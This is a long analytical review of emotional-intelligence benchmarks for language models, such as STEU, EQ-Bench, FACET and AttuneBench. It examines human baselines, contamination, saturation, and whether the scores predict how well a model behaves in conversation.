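Lv and colleagues chose Elo ratings for FACET's dialogues because judges tend to drift and contradict themselves when they use a rating scale. Comparing two replies avoids the scale, as ranking does in the MSCEIT 2. EQ-Bench's documentation reports that pairwise comparisons separate models, especially the strongest ones, much better than the rubric does. The comparisons cost about $10 to $20 per model, while a rubric pass costs $1.50.

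These are good reasons to expect more consistent results, but consistent results can still be wrong. A judge that always chose the longer reply would be perfectly consistent, and it would separate wordy models from brief ones very well. Supporters of pairwise judging therefore also need evidence that the judge's choices match people's.

So far, that evidence is stronger for ratings of specific behaviours than for overall comparisons. Kumar and colleagues' model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other when it answered narrow questions on a scale. In AttuneBench, where models had to choose between whole replies, the best model was right about two-thirds of the time. The two studies used different models and conversations, and predicting one person's taste is harder than noticing that a helper asked a question, so they don't show that rating is better in general.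 But a good result on narrow ratings is not enough reason to trust a leaderboard built from overall preferences.

In a fairer test, one judge would both rate and compare the same replies, and the people who received them would then say which they preferred. EQ-Bench 3's role-plays can't provide recipients' preferences because the people in them are invented, so only onlookers can say which reply was better.

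## What does it mean that models outscore people?

Unlike conversations graded by a model judge, tests that psychologists wrote for people let researchers compare a model's score with a human one. Schlegel and colleagues made this comparison in the winter of 2024–25 with ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They gave each model every test ten times. Overall, the models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. The table shows the averages for each test.

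| Test | Average of six models | Lowest and highest model | People | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 78% | 75–83% | 52% | 112 Australian undergraduates |
| STEU | 78% | 72–85% | 60% | 200 Australian undergraduates |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85% | 80–90% | 67% | 180 online workers |
| GECo, regulating one's own emotions | 86% | 78–92% | 56% | 149 students and university staff |
| GECo, managing other people's emotions | 75% | 67–85% | 45% | the same 149 |

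Every model beat the human average on every test, but many people score above that average too. On GEMOK-Blends, the standard deviation among people was 18 percentage points, so a person one standard deviation above average did as well as the models. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in six scored at least that high. The share would be about one in twelve on the STEU and about one in twenty on the GECo's management section.

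The six models also tended to succeed and fail on the same items. Their intraclass correlation across 105 items was 0.88, where 1 would mean that each item was equally easy for every model. If that figure describes the average of all six models, as such figures often do, the agreement between any two would be about 0.55.

Some of the same items were difficult for both models and people. The share of people who got an item right correlated at 0.46 with the share of correct answers from the models. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that both may use the cues in the text in similar ways. But an obvious answer is easy for everyone, and anyone who understands the scene loses a point when the gold label is wrong. Either would produce some correlation even if people and models reasoned quite differently. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) shows how similarity can break down. GPT-4o's mistakes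 in reading people's eyes had much the same structure as human mistakes when the faces were upright, but not when they were upside down.

### Is the comparison fair?

Most of the human scores come from students in their early twenties, who may have little experience of bosses, clients and redundancies. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that most claims that models outperform people rest on poorly described human baselines. It recommends publishing every participant's answers so readers can see how the best and worst did.

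Motivation also affects human scores. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on a distinction between performance, what a test-taker does on the day, and competence, what they are able to do. Boredom can lead a student to skim the last ten of 44 vignettes and perform below their competence, but it doesn't affect a model's score.

The second half of Schlegel and colleagues' project provides a newer comparison. British and American adults with an average age in the late thirties took three of the same tests, averaging 68% on GEMOK-Blends and 54% on both the regulation and management sections of the GECo. Against these adults, the models' lead on the management section falls from 30 points to 21, but their lead on the other two tests hardly changes. The students' youth therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

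The human score on the STEM also looks doubtful because its standard deviation was only 7 percentage points, about what luck alone would produce if equally able people answered 44 right-or-wrong questions. The Australian study probably gave partial credit according to the experts' votes. If so, even the best answer to Surbhi's question would earn only 0.83, and a perfect test-taker would score well below 100%. Schlegel and colleagues marked the models' answers right or wrong, so the human score of 52% and the models' 78% may be on different scales. Leaving out the STEM barely changes the overall result, since models average 81% on the other four tests and people average 57%.

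The significance tests also overstate the evidence. They treat the 60 runs on each test as 60 separate test-takers, when there were only six models. DeepSeek V3 got the same score in all ten of its runs on GEMOK-Blends, so nine of them added almost nothing. Repeated runs can show how consistent one model is without showing how the next model will do. For these six models, the result is clear without a significance test, because all thirty of their average scores were above the human averages.

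### Could the models have seen the questions?

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The full item lists of the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends are in journals' online supplements, so the models' training data may well include them.

Contamination is unlikely to explain the models' whole lead over people. If the models scored well mainly because they had memorized test items, their lead should have been largest on the public tests. But they led by 30 points on the GECo's regulation section, whose items are under copyright, and by 18 on the public STEU. This evidence is rough, because the tests differ in difficulty and had different human samples, and copyrighted items sometimes leak.

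Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested directly for contamination in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, using 21 models and four questionnaires on personality, values and morals. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's wording. On average, the replies were no closer to the real items than a short description of the trait would be. They then hid the most informative word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". The models recovered the word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

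The models were also very good at naming the trait that each item measured, but that is weaker evidence of memorisation, because anyone who knows what "reserved" means can guess that the item concerns extraversion. The missing-word test would work better on the STEU. A model that completes "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for ... Alfonso's work" with "leaves", and also supplies the missing word on most other items, has probably seen the test.

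### The case that models know about emotions

Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how to regulate them, not that the models feel anything. Their argument rests on the variety of the tests, which cover work and private life, short and long scenes, and both understanding and managing emotions. A trick that worked on one test would probably fail on another.

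In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), three very small models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among the STEU's five options (Tiny Llama 24%, Phi-2 21% and Falcon-7B 15%). The questions therefore can't be so badly written that any language model can answer them, and the larger models must have learned something that these three hadn't.

Schlegel and colleagues also suggest that models apply this knowledge more steadily than people do, since moods and tiredness don't affect them. But in *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that information about the user can affect models' answers. They gave 15 models the STEU with and without a description of the user, as if the chatbot remembered who it was talking to. The questions concern other people, so the user's life should make no difference. The researchers had also removed nine questions that annotators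 expected people from privileged and disadvantaged backgrounds to answer differently.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% when given no description of the user, 80% when the user was described as privileged and 77% when the user was described as disadvantaged. In one example, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The gold label is joy, but the model's answer changed to pride for a privileged user and relief for a disadvantaged one. Accuracy changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. An irrelevant detail can evidently stop a model from giving the keyed answer when it otherwise would.

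### When ChatGPT-4 writes the test

Schlegel and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of the five tests, after telling it the correct answers to the original questions it had missed. It wrote 105 new items and decided which answers were correct, while the researchers adjusted their prompts until the items had the right format.

A group of 434 people rated 3,174 pairs of scenes for similarity, to check whether the new scenes were just old ones reworded. Only 12% of the new scenes were rated 5 or more out of 7 for similarity to any original. Another 467 people then took an original test and its new version, without knowing that a machine had written one of them. Consistency in the table is Cronbach's alpha.

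| Test | Average score, original | Average score, new | Consistency, original | Consistency, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 69% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| STEU, short form | 63% | 62% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| GECo, regulation | 54% | 65% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| GECo, management | 54% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Across all 467 people, the averages were 62% for the original tests and 63% for the new ones, within the limit for equivalence that the researchers had set in advance. But the individual tests were far from equivalent. The new STEM was much easier than the original and the new GEMOK-Blends much harder, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

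Difficulty was also the only property that passed the equivalence test. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the team's summary for general readers, describes the new tests as similar in reliability and validity too. The average differences were small, so that description loosely fits the data, but the data don't rule out that the new tests are somewhat worse.

A low human score on these tests could mean that ChatGPT-4 wrote hard questions or that it chose wrong answers. On the new GEMOK-Blends, people disagreed with ChatGPT-4's labels more than half the time. If those items were just hard, the most able people should still have done better on them, and the test should have ranked people much as the original did. Instead, consistency fell, and scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.27. People also rated the clarity of the new scenes at 74 out of 100, compared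 with 86 for the originals. On several items, very few people chose ChatGPT-4's answer. These results suggest ambiguous scenes or wrong labels more than difficulty.

The new STEU was as difficult as the original, but its consistency was only 0.11, which means that doing well on some questions barely predicted how someone would do on the rest. Wrong labels could cause that, but so could questions that test unrelated bits of knowledge, since someone may know what causes relief without knowing what causes pride. The total score still correlated at 0.42 with the original STEU and at 0.38 with GEMOK-Blends, which would be unlikely if most of the labels were wrong. The drop in consistency may also be partly due to chance. Schlegel and colleagues call it significant, but its p-value was 0.098 after correction for multiple comparisons.

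High consistency isn't always a good sign. The new regulation test reached a consistency of 0.94, but people sorted its scenes into fewer groups than the original test's, so they found the new scenes more alike. Someone who worked out what kind of thought ChatGPT-4 considered helpful could have used the same rule throughout the test.

Specialists could settle which labels are wrong by answering the new items without seeing ChatGPT-4's choices. Researchers could also check what the highest scorers on the original tests chose on the new items. If most of them picked the same "wrong" option, the label is probably wrong. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can draft items but can't replace the studies that weed out bad ones, and their figures support this. ChatGPT-4's knowledge also appears uneven, since it could write everyday problems with a solution that nearly everyone accepted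 but was much less reliable when it had to describe two emotions at once and name them both.

### Earlier comparisons with people

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) addressed some of these problems in advance. It used a German teamwork test whose answer key is available only on request. For each of twelve situations, the test-taker picks the best and the worst of four actions, and scores can range from −24 to +24. The key comes from 109 experts, mostly experienced consultants in team development.

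The human sample was also harder to beat. The 276 people in it were applying to become pilots and took the test as part of the selection, so they had good reason to try. They were young and mostly male, and the researchers expected them to outscore the general population.

| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com's assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 |
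| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 |

Claude, Copilot and You.com's assistant scored significantly higher than the applicants, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as them. The lead is much less uniform than in Schlegel and colleagues' study, probably in large part because the applicants were motivated. The researchers also helped the chatbots a little by reminding them to pick one best and one worst option when they failed to commit to an answer.

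The results for single items show a weakness that is not visible in the total scores. In the ninth situation, 59% of the applicants chose the action that the experts considered best, but none of the five chatbots chose it in any of their ten runs. The experts' choice may be debatable, but since most applicants agreed with it, a shared error among the models seems more likely. The chatbots' ratings of how well each action would work also correlated at 0.81 to 0.98 with each other, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 with the experts' ratings, so asking several chatbots the same question does not provide independent opinions.

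Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4 the Russian version of the MSCEIT three times, without the sections that use pictures. The human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 on understanding emotions and 103 to 110 on managing them, but only 85 to 88 on using emotions to help with thinking. The researchers suspect that using emotions in this way depends on experience that people seldom write down.

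The answer format may partly explain why GPT-4 did better on some branches than others. Understanding is the only branch of the original MSCEIT without five-point rating scales, and GPT-4 did best there. In both sections on using emotions, its answers to 40% of the questions changed from run to run, so some of the low score may reflect inconsistent use of the scale. But GPT-4 was more consistent on managing emotions, which also uses ratings, so the format can't explain all of the differences.

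Vzorin and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to justify 25 of its answers on the understanding sections. Two psychologists judged its explanations for five of the 19 correct answers meaningless, for example because they paraphrased the question. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* recommends that systems be able to explain their inferences before anyone calls them superhuman, and GPT-4 often couldn't do so in this small sample.

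One of the earliest results is also the most lopsided. *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, 2023) used the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), which has 20 scenes and no answer options. The test-taker writes how two people in each scene would feel. ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100 in January 2023 and 98 in February, while a sample of 750 French people averaged 56 for men and 59 for women. ChatGPT also scored 24 out of 25 on five new scenes that the researchers wrote, so contamination is an unlikely explanation.

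According to *Levels of Emotional Awareness*, the developers of the LEAS wanted to measure how differentiated and complex people's descriptions of emotion are, so the test doesn't reward correct answers in the usual sense. An answer that gives each person a mixture of distinct feelings scores much higher than "She'd feel bad." In *Development and validation of a computer program for measuring emotional awareness*, scores from a program that analyses the text of German answers correlated at 0.97 with hand scores, so the choice of emotion words probably determines most of the score.

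ChatGPT's replies suit such a scale well. When a boss praised someone's work, ChatGPT answered in January that the employee would feel proud and accomplished. In February it added validation, relief and motivation, and said the boss would feel grateful and proud too. Two psychologists rated ChatGPT's answers 9.8 out of 10 for how well the emotions fitted the scenes, so it wasn't listing feelings at random. But they didn't rate any human answers, and a person who writes only "relieved" may have understood the scene just as well.

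### Are these tests now too easy?

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The LEAS became saturated quickly. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97 out of 100.

The STEU is also close to its ceiling. In Fang and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, got 30 of the 33 remaining questions right, and three other models got 28. Even Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, got 73%, compared with the students' 60% on the full test. Much stronger models have come out since, so there is probably little room left for improvement. When a model makes only three errors, one disputed label makes a large difference.

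*How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (Psychiatric Times, February 2026) treats it as unsurprising that chatbots consistently beat people on the available tests. Beating people is now a poor way to tell good models apart, since nearly all of them do it.

Models score further below the maximum on newer benchmarks. Lv and colleagues report that nine models from 2025 averaged between 47% and 64% in Chinese and between 40% and 57% in English on FACET's questions with fixed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in both languages. No model exceeded 38% on recognising hidden emotions in English. GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored 67 out of 100 on CHIARO.

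These lower scores don't necessarily mean that the new questions require more emotional skill. FACET gives no credit for near misses, and some of CHIARO's labels depend on its own conventions. Arbitrary labels can keep a benchmark unsaturated for years, so before treating the remaining errors as a challenge for models, its makers need to find out how many of those errors careful people would also make.

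### Closer to whom?

A score measures agreement with an answer key, so when a model outscores people, its answers matched the key more often than theirs did. How impressive that is depends on where the key came from.

When a model outscores people on a test scored by consensus, its answers are closer to the crowd's than most individuals' answers are. On SECEU, GPT-4 came closer to the consensus than the typical student did. Language models have an advantage on such tests because they learned from the writing of a great many people and can reproduce what people tend to say.

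When an expert panel sets the answer key, a model that outscores people has predicted the panel's preferences better than they did. It may even outscore the panel's own members. If each expert chose the majority's answer 75% of the time, a model that scored 80% would agree with the majority more often than the average expert. The model would be an excellent guide to what the panel thinks, but whether its advice works better than an expert's would depend on whether the panel was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 19.4 on the teamwork test is good evidence that it can predict what German consultants recommend.

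Most of Schlegel and colleagues' tests have answer keys based on theory, so the high scores show that the models apply those theories more accurately than students do. The models were probably trained on a good deal of text about the theories, which most of the students hadn't read. A fairer human baseline would be people who had spent an hour learning how Roseman distinguishes joy from relief. If their scores on the STEU rose from 60% to 80%, the models' lead would mostly reflect knowledge of the theory. If they stayed near 60%, the lead would have to come from something else, such as skill at applying the theory to unfamiliar scenes.

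A model's familiarity with research is less of a problem under veridical scoring, because a test like Mayer and colleagues' MSCEIT 2 is meant to reward knowing what studies have found. A model that scored well above 100 would know more than most people about emotions in general, to the extent that the research is right and the items represent it fairly.

Only target scoring can show that a model reads a particular person better than other people do. The language models that Li and colleagues tested were better than human readers at matching writers' own labels, but both mostly failed at the task.

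## Do the scores measure emotional skill, and do they predict behaviour in conversation?

A model that matches an answer key better than people do may still handle an upset user badly. Whether its score predicts how it will behave depends on the test's construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how psychologists check this. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities, and predict something outside the test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and scores on these benchmarks should correlate more with each other than with scores on benchmarks of other abilities.

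An emotional intelligence test should also give roughly the same score when someone rewords its questions without changing their meaning. If developers are to use it to choose a model, people who talk to high-scoring models should fare better than people who talk to low-scoring ones. Many benchmark makers skip such checks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, almost half of which offered no evidence of construct validity.

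### EQ-Bench and general ability

In 2023, Paech compared language models' scores on EQ-Bench, which has 60 questions about emotions, with their scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from many fields. The correlation was 0.97. Paech had expected a close relationship and welcomed it. On this view, working out what two people in a quarrel feel takes the same broad understanding as answering other hard questions. Emotional understanding and general ability should also be more closely related in models than in people, because models have similar architectures and learn from similarly wide-ranging text. EQ-Bench could then be used to estimate general ability with far fewer questions than MMLU.

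Lubrano and colleagues see the same 0.97 correlation between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores as a problem, because it leaves unclear whether EQ-Bench isolates emotional intelligence. At that correlation, the two sets of scores share about 94% of their variation, and some of the remaining 6% is chance. Both readings can be right, since emotional understanding may depend on general ability, and a developer who already knows a model's MMLU score may still learn very little from EQ-Bench.

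EQ-Bench agreed much less with SECEU, the other emotional test of the time. Across the nine models with scores on both, the correlation is only about 0.2. SECEU may well be the reason, since it rewards flat answers, but EQ-Bench still has no support from another test of the same ability. Paech suggested a better check, which was to give several models standard emotional intelligence tests and compare the results.

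The correlation of 0.97 also depends a lot on which models Paech compared. Of the 16 models with both scores in EQ-Bench's appendix, the weakest got 27% on MMLU, hardly better than guessing, and GPT-4 got 86%. A range this wide can produce a strong correlation even between measures of different things. For example, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age, but the correlation would be much weaker among ten-year-olds.

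A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's emotional score is its general ability plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the models' general abilities have a standard deviation of 14 points, the correlation between ability and emotional score is

14 / √(14² + 3.5²) = 0.97

If the models are closer in strength, with a standard deviation of 2 points, it is

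2 / √(2² + 3.5²) = 0.50

The test is the same in both cases, but the unrelated part of the score, which could be emotional skill or noise, matters much more when the models are otherwise alike.

Paech's data show the same pattern. Among the eight models that scored at least 63% on MMLU, the correlation between MMLU and EQ-Bench scores falls to about 0.79. Without GPT-4 it falls to about 0.49, though seven models are too few for a precise figure. OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 70B had almost the same MMLU scores (64% and 63%) but scored 37 and 52 on EQ-Bench, so EQ-Bench evidently measured something that MMLU missed. This may have been emotional understanding, but OpenChat is also about a tenth of Llama's size, and Paech observed that EQ-Bench scores vary with model size more than scores on other benchmarks do.

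Other benchmarks share some of this inflation. *One Capability or Many?* describes a study of 591 models in which twelve tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average. In another analysis it cites, removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A high correlation with MMLU therefore comes partly from comparing models of very different sizes, as it would for any test, and the 0.97 shouldn't be quoted for today's leading models, which are much closer together.

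### How FACET compares answers with replies

FACET is more useful for this question because the same nine models, all from 2025, both answer questions and write replies. It has 480 items in Chinese, each with an English version. Of these, 300 have fixed answers, 60 for each of five tasks. The tasks are to recognise an emotion a speaker expresses openly, recognise one a speaker hides, predict how someone will feel, choose what to do in a social dilemma such as the best man's, and rate a person's suicide risk from 1 to 5.

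The other items ask for a reply to a user, and a model judge compares the replies on whether they have a fitting tone, show understanding, help the user explore the feeling, help the user cope, and sound natural. In one example, a user's father needs risky heart surgery, the family disagrees about what to do, and the user hates being so indecisive. The poor reply recommends gathering information and reaching a consensus, while the good one says the hesitation comes from love and suggests starting with what to ask the doctor.

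Lv and colleagues had seven psychologists and psychotherapists revise the items. The nine models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped to draft the items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge. The table shows each model's average on the questions with fixed answers and its rank in conversation.

| Model | Chinese questions | Rank in Chinese conversation | English questions | Rank in English conversation |
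|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 3 | 57% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 9 | 54% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 7 | 53% | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 8 | 47% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 4 | 44% | 2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54% | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 2 | 47% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47% | 6 | 40% | 9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 47% | 5 | 44% | 3 |

GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than Kimi K2 on the Chinese questions, but it won only 12% of their decided comparisons in Chinese conversation and 1% in English. Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in language models is "fragmented", meaning that a model can be good at recognising and reasoning about emotions without being good at responding to them.

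### Are hidden emotions really the bottleneck?

Lv and colleagues also call hidden emotions a universal bottleneck, because no model got more than 38% of them right in English. Part of the difficulty seems to come from the test itself, judging by the scores for the five tasks averaged over the nine models.

| Task | Answer options | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed emotions | 62 emotion labels | 60% | 51% |
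| Hidden emotions | 62 emotion labels | 47% | 29% |
| Predicting emotions | 62 emotion labels | 48% | 43% |
| Social dilemmas | Possible actions | 64% | 64% |
| Suicide risk | Five levels | 57% | 54% |

Scores fell by 5 to 18 points in English on the three tasks that use the emotion list, and by no more than about 2 points on the other two. The list is a plausible explanation, since models that were simply worse at emotional reasoning in English should also have done worse on the social dilemmas. Lv and colleagues chose its labels partly for their relevance to Chinese expression, and the English version includes "sentiment", "complacency" and "grievance", which English speakers seldom use to say how they feel. "Grievance" presumably translates *weiqu*, a common Chinese word for the hurt of being wronged.

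The list of labels can't explain the whole drop, because openly expressed emotions use the same labels and their scores fell only half as much. Hidden emotions depend on sarcasm and politeness, which translation can easily damage, as in Mary's offer to "avoid" her husband's chat. But even in Chinese, models scored 13 points lower on hidden emotions than on open ones. That gap probably reflects a real difficulty, though careful readers are also most likely to disagree with the answer key on hidden emotions.

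Researchers could give the English items to English speakers to see how much of the gap is due to the models. They could also give partial credit for near misses. AttuneBench does this by placing emotion words on scales of pleasantness and intensity, so a model that answers "jittery" when the participant reported "nervous" gets most of the credit.

### Is emotional intelligence fragmented?

The evidence for fragmentation goes beyond GPT-5's odd result. Each half of FACET ranks the nine models fairly consistently across Chinese and English, with correlations of about 0.87 for the question scores and 0.55 for the conversation ratings. But the two halves don't rank the models similarly within either language. Question scores and conversation ratings correlate at about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English.

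Nine models are too few to rule out a moderately positive relationship. GPT-5 also strongly influences these figures, and without it the Chinese correlation rises to about 0.07. So there is no sign that models with better answers give worse replies, and little sign that they give better ones.

The two halves test different skills, but they also differ in format and scoring. One uses multiple choice and an expert key, while the other uses free writing and a model judge. Different scores on the two halves therefore don't necessarily show that the skills are separate, just as students who do well in multiple-choice exams but write poor essays on the same subject don't necessarily have two separate kinds of knowledge.

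The judging criteria also favour a particular style. The psychologists told the judge to penalise stock phrases, numbered advice and English replies of more than 300 words. GPT-5 tends to offer structured lists of options, so it would have lost some comparisons because of its format. A user could change the format by asking for a short reply without lists. If GPT-5 then moved to the middle of the table, its last place would have reflected its default format more than a lack of skill. The default still matters, since someone who has just been hurt probably won't think to ask for a different format.

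GPT-5's separate ratings in English fit this explanation. It ranked second of the nine models at helping users cope, but last at matching their tone and sounding natural. Its replies seem to have been potentially helpful but badly worded. The overall rank doesn't show this, or how often GPT-5 won. In Chinese, it won about 35% of its decided comparisons with Doubao, the top-ranked model. Under ordinary Elo, the gap between their ratings would predict about 8%, but FACET's ratings give extra weight to large victories.

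The ranking's reliability also depends on the judge. Lv and colleagues compared seven candidate judges with three psychologists, using 405 expert judgements. GPT-5 had the highest overall kappa (0.67), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.64). They chose Gemini because it was more consistent across the five qualities and agreed best with the experts on naturalness (0.57, against 0.43 for GPT-5). Naturalness was still the quality on which Gemini agreed least with the experts, and the one on which GPT-5 itself received its lowest ratings in both languages.

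Gemini judged the replies without model names and doesn't seem to have favoured its own. It ranked them seventh in English and last at helping users cope.

Lubrano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models and real conversations. In AttuneBench, a model's rank on recognising emotions was a poor guide to its rank on predicting preferred replies. But ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on exact emotion labels. Scores that close together are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything, for the same reason that EQ-Bench's correlation with MMLU shrinks among similar models. The 0.97 correlation and the apparent independence of emotional skills may both depend partly on which models the researchers chose.

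AttuneBench's better evidence comes from measures on which the models differed. Qwen 2.5 72B was the best at predicting how participants would rate a whole conversation on the four branches of emotional intelligence, but the worst at predicting which reply they would prefer. Across the eleven models, skill at predicting preferred replies had a rank correlation of −0.36 with skill at predicting participants' yes-or-no answers about the behaviour they wanted. Both of these tasks require the model to take the participant's point of view, so it is hard to explain the negative correlation by saying that one tests feelings and the other tests replies.

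Together, the two benchmarks give fairly good reason not to assume a model will reply well to users because it answers test questions well. They don't yet show that recognising and responding to emotions are separate abilities in a model. To separate skill from format, researchers could test each skill with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. For example, a model could choose between two replies in a multiple-choice item, and say in its own words what a user seems to be hiding. If its recognition scores agreed across formats but still failed to predict how well it replies, the case for separate abilities would be much stronger.

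### Do scores survive rewording and distraction?

Mathematics gives a rough idea of how stable a score should be when questions are reworded. *TEMPER* (2026) reworded maths problems in neutral language, and the accuracy of eighteen models changed by only about 1% on average. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes how to do this on a large scale, by generating five paraphrases of each question and keeping the answer options in their original order.

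Emotional questions need more care because a harmless-looking paraphrase can change the feeling. If Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor "loses his job" instead of leaving, some people would feel guilty about their relief. So people would need to answer the reworded questions too, to check that the gold label still holds. Making small changes that should alter the answer would also help. If Susan's mother has already heard about the job offer when she finds her daughter crying, "delight" becomes a sensible answer. A model that still chooses "nervousness" may have memorised the original question.

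In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) placed the correct option in EmoBench questions at A, B, C and D in turn, without changing the wording. On the questions about what to do or say, GPT-4's accuracy averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 7 points across the four positions. Llama 3 70B averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Testing Llama with only one arrangement could easily have given a score that was off by 12 points, the whole gap between the two models.

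The same researchers did reword a related test, which asks what characters in a story intend. When they changed the characters' names and genders, every model gave the same answer as before more than 90% of the time. This is reassuring, although changing names is a very mild form of rewording.

Models were far less consistent on questionnaires about attitudes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that after one change to the prompt that didn't alter its meaning, Qwen 2.5 7B gave consistent answers only 19% of the time on a sexism questionnaire. This was a small model, and such questionnaires have no right answers, so models probably answer more consistently on emotional tests with clear answer keys.

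Irrelevant text can lower scores more than rewording does. Besides adding descriptions of the user, Fang and colleagues put unrelated text before the STEU's questions. One version used a question and answer from a test of long documents, followed by an instruction to ignore it. The other used somebody else's conversation with a chatbot.

| Before the question | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
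| Nothing | 69% | 64% |
| Unrelated question and answer | 53% | 41% |
| Unrelated conversation | 44% | 44% |

The two starting scores appear to come from slightly different sets of STEU questions, but that could hardly account for losses of 16 to 25 points. The models had the same knowledge of emotions throughout but failed to apply it when the prompt was cluttered. This also affects how to interpret the study's main result. When a description of the user lowered a model's score, some of the loss may have come from general distraction rather than from beliefs about rich or poor people. Distraction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the descriptions of privileged and disadvantaged users had somewhat different effects on several models.

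Neither of these two models was among the strongest even in 2025, and current models are probably less affected by irrelevant text. But people rarely start a chatbot conversation with an emotional question. They usually raise it after a long discussion of something else, and a score from a prompt without that earlier text may overstate how well the model will understand them.

### Do higher scores mean better conversations?

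*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* points out that the STEU tests whether a model can name an emotion, not whether its next action would help or harm anyone. A benchmark's maker can answer this objection by showing that the scores predict an outcome for users.

Paech found that EQ-Bench scores correlated at 0.94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Those ratings come from real users, so they are a better standard than another exam. But among the ten models with scores on all three measures, MMLU, a test of general knowledge, predicted the Arena ratings slightly better than EQ-Bench did (0.98 compared with 0.94). The models differed widely in strength, which raises both figures, and Arena users ask about many things besides feelings. Even so, testing emotional understanding instead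 of general knowledge gave no advantage in predicting which model people would prefer.

That comparison with a general test is the right one to make. *One Capability or Many?* describes a set of occupational benchmarks whose makers checked whether they predicted performance on realistic work tasks better than general benchmarks did. Across ten models, the occupational benchmarks predicted performance at least as well as the general ones in most comparisons. The makers of an emotional benchmark could run the same check, using ratings from people who had just been through a difficult conversation as the outcome to predict.

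AttuneBench uses real participants, and its results suggest where tests with invented characters might mislead. Five of its eleven participants reported a mental health diagnosis. All eleven models were worse at following these participants' emotions, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.31 for the others. Five people can't represent everyone with a diagnosis, and Lubrano and colleagues think the list of emotions may suit them less well. But a test about what most people would feel couldn't have revealed the gap, and people with anxiety or depression may be among those who rely on chatbots most.

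The models' accuracy in judging how the chatbot had behaved also fell as conversations went on, from 87% in the first third to 83% in the last. The drop is small, but participants could stop after five exchanges, and many people talk to chatbots for much longer.

Lubrano and colleagues warn that a high score on their benchmark shows that a model accurately predicts what participants preferred, not that it is safe for vulnerable people. The models they scored read transcripts of participants' conversations, usually with a different model, and predicted the participants' answers. FACET's users and EQ-Bench's characters are invented, so none of the three benchmarks relates a model's score to how its own users felt later.

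AttuneBench has some of the data needed for a first test. Its participants talked to eight models and rated their mood before and after each conversation, and in 40 of the 200 conversations their mood got worse. Researchers could run EmoBench or FACET on the same eight models and see whether the models with higher scores left people in a better mood. With about 25 conversations per model, this comparison could detect only a large difference. Mood right after a chat is also a limited measure, because someone told that they owe a friend an apology may feel worse for an hour but be glad of the advice a week later.

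A larger study could randomly assign people to a model with a high score or a low one, and ask them a few weeks later how the problem turned out. It would need to include models of similar general ability, because otherwise the better conversations might only reflect a more capable model. The participants would also have to judge the outcome themselves, since Kumar and colleagues' experts barely agreed with the people who received the support.
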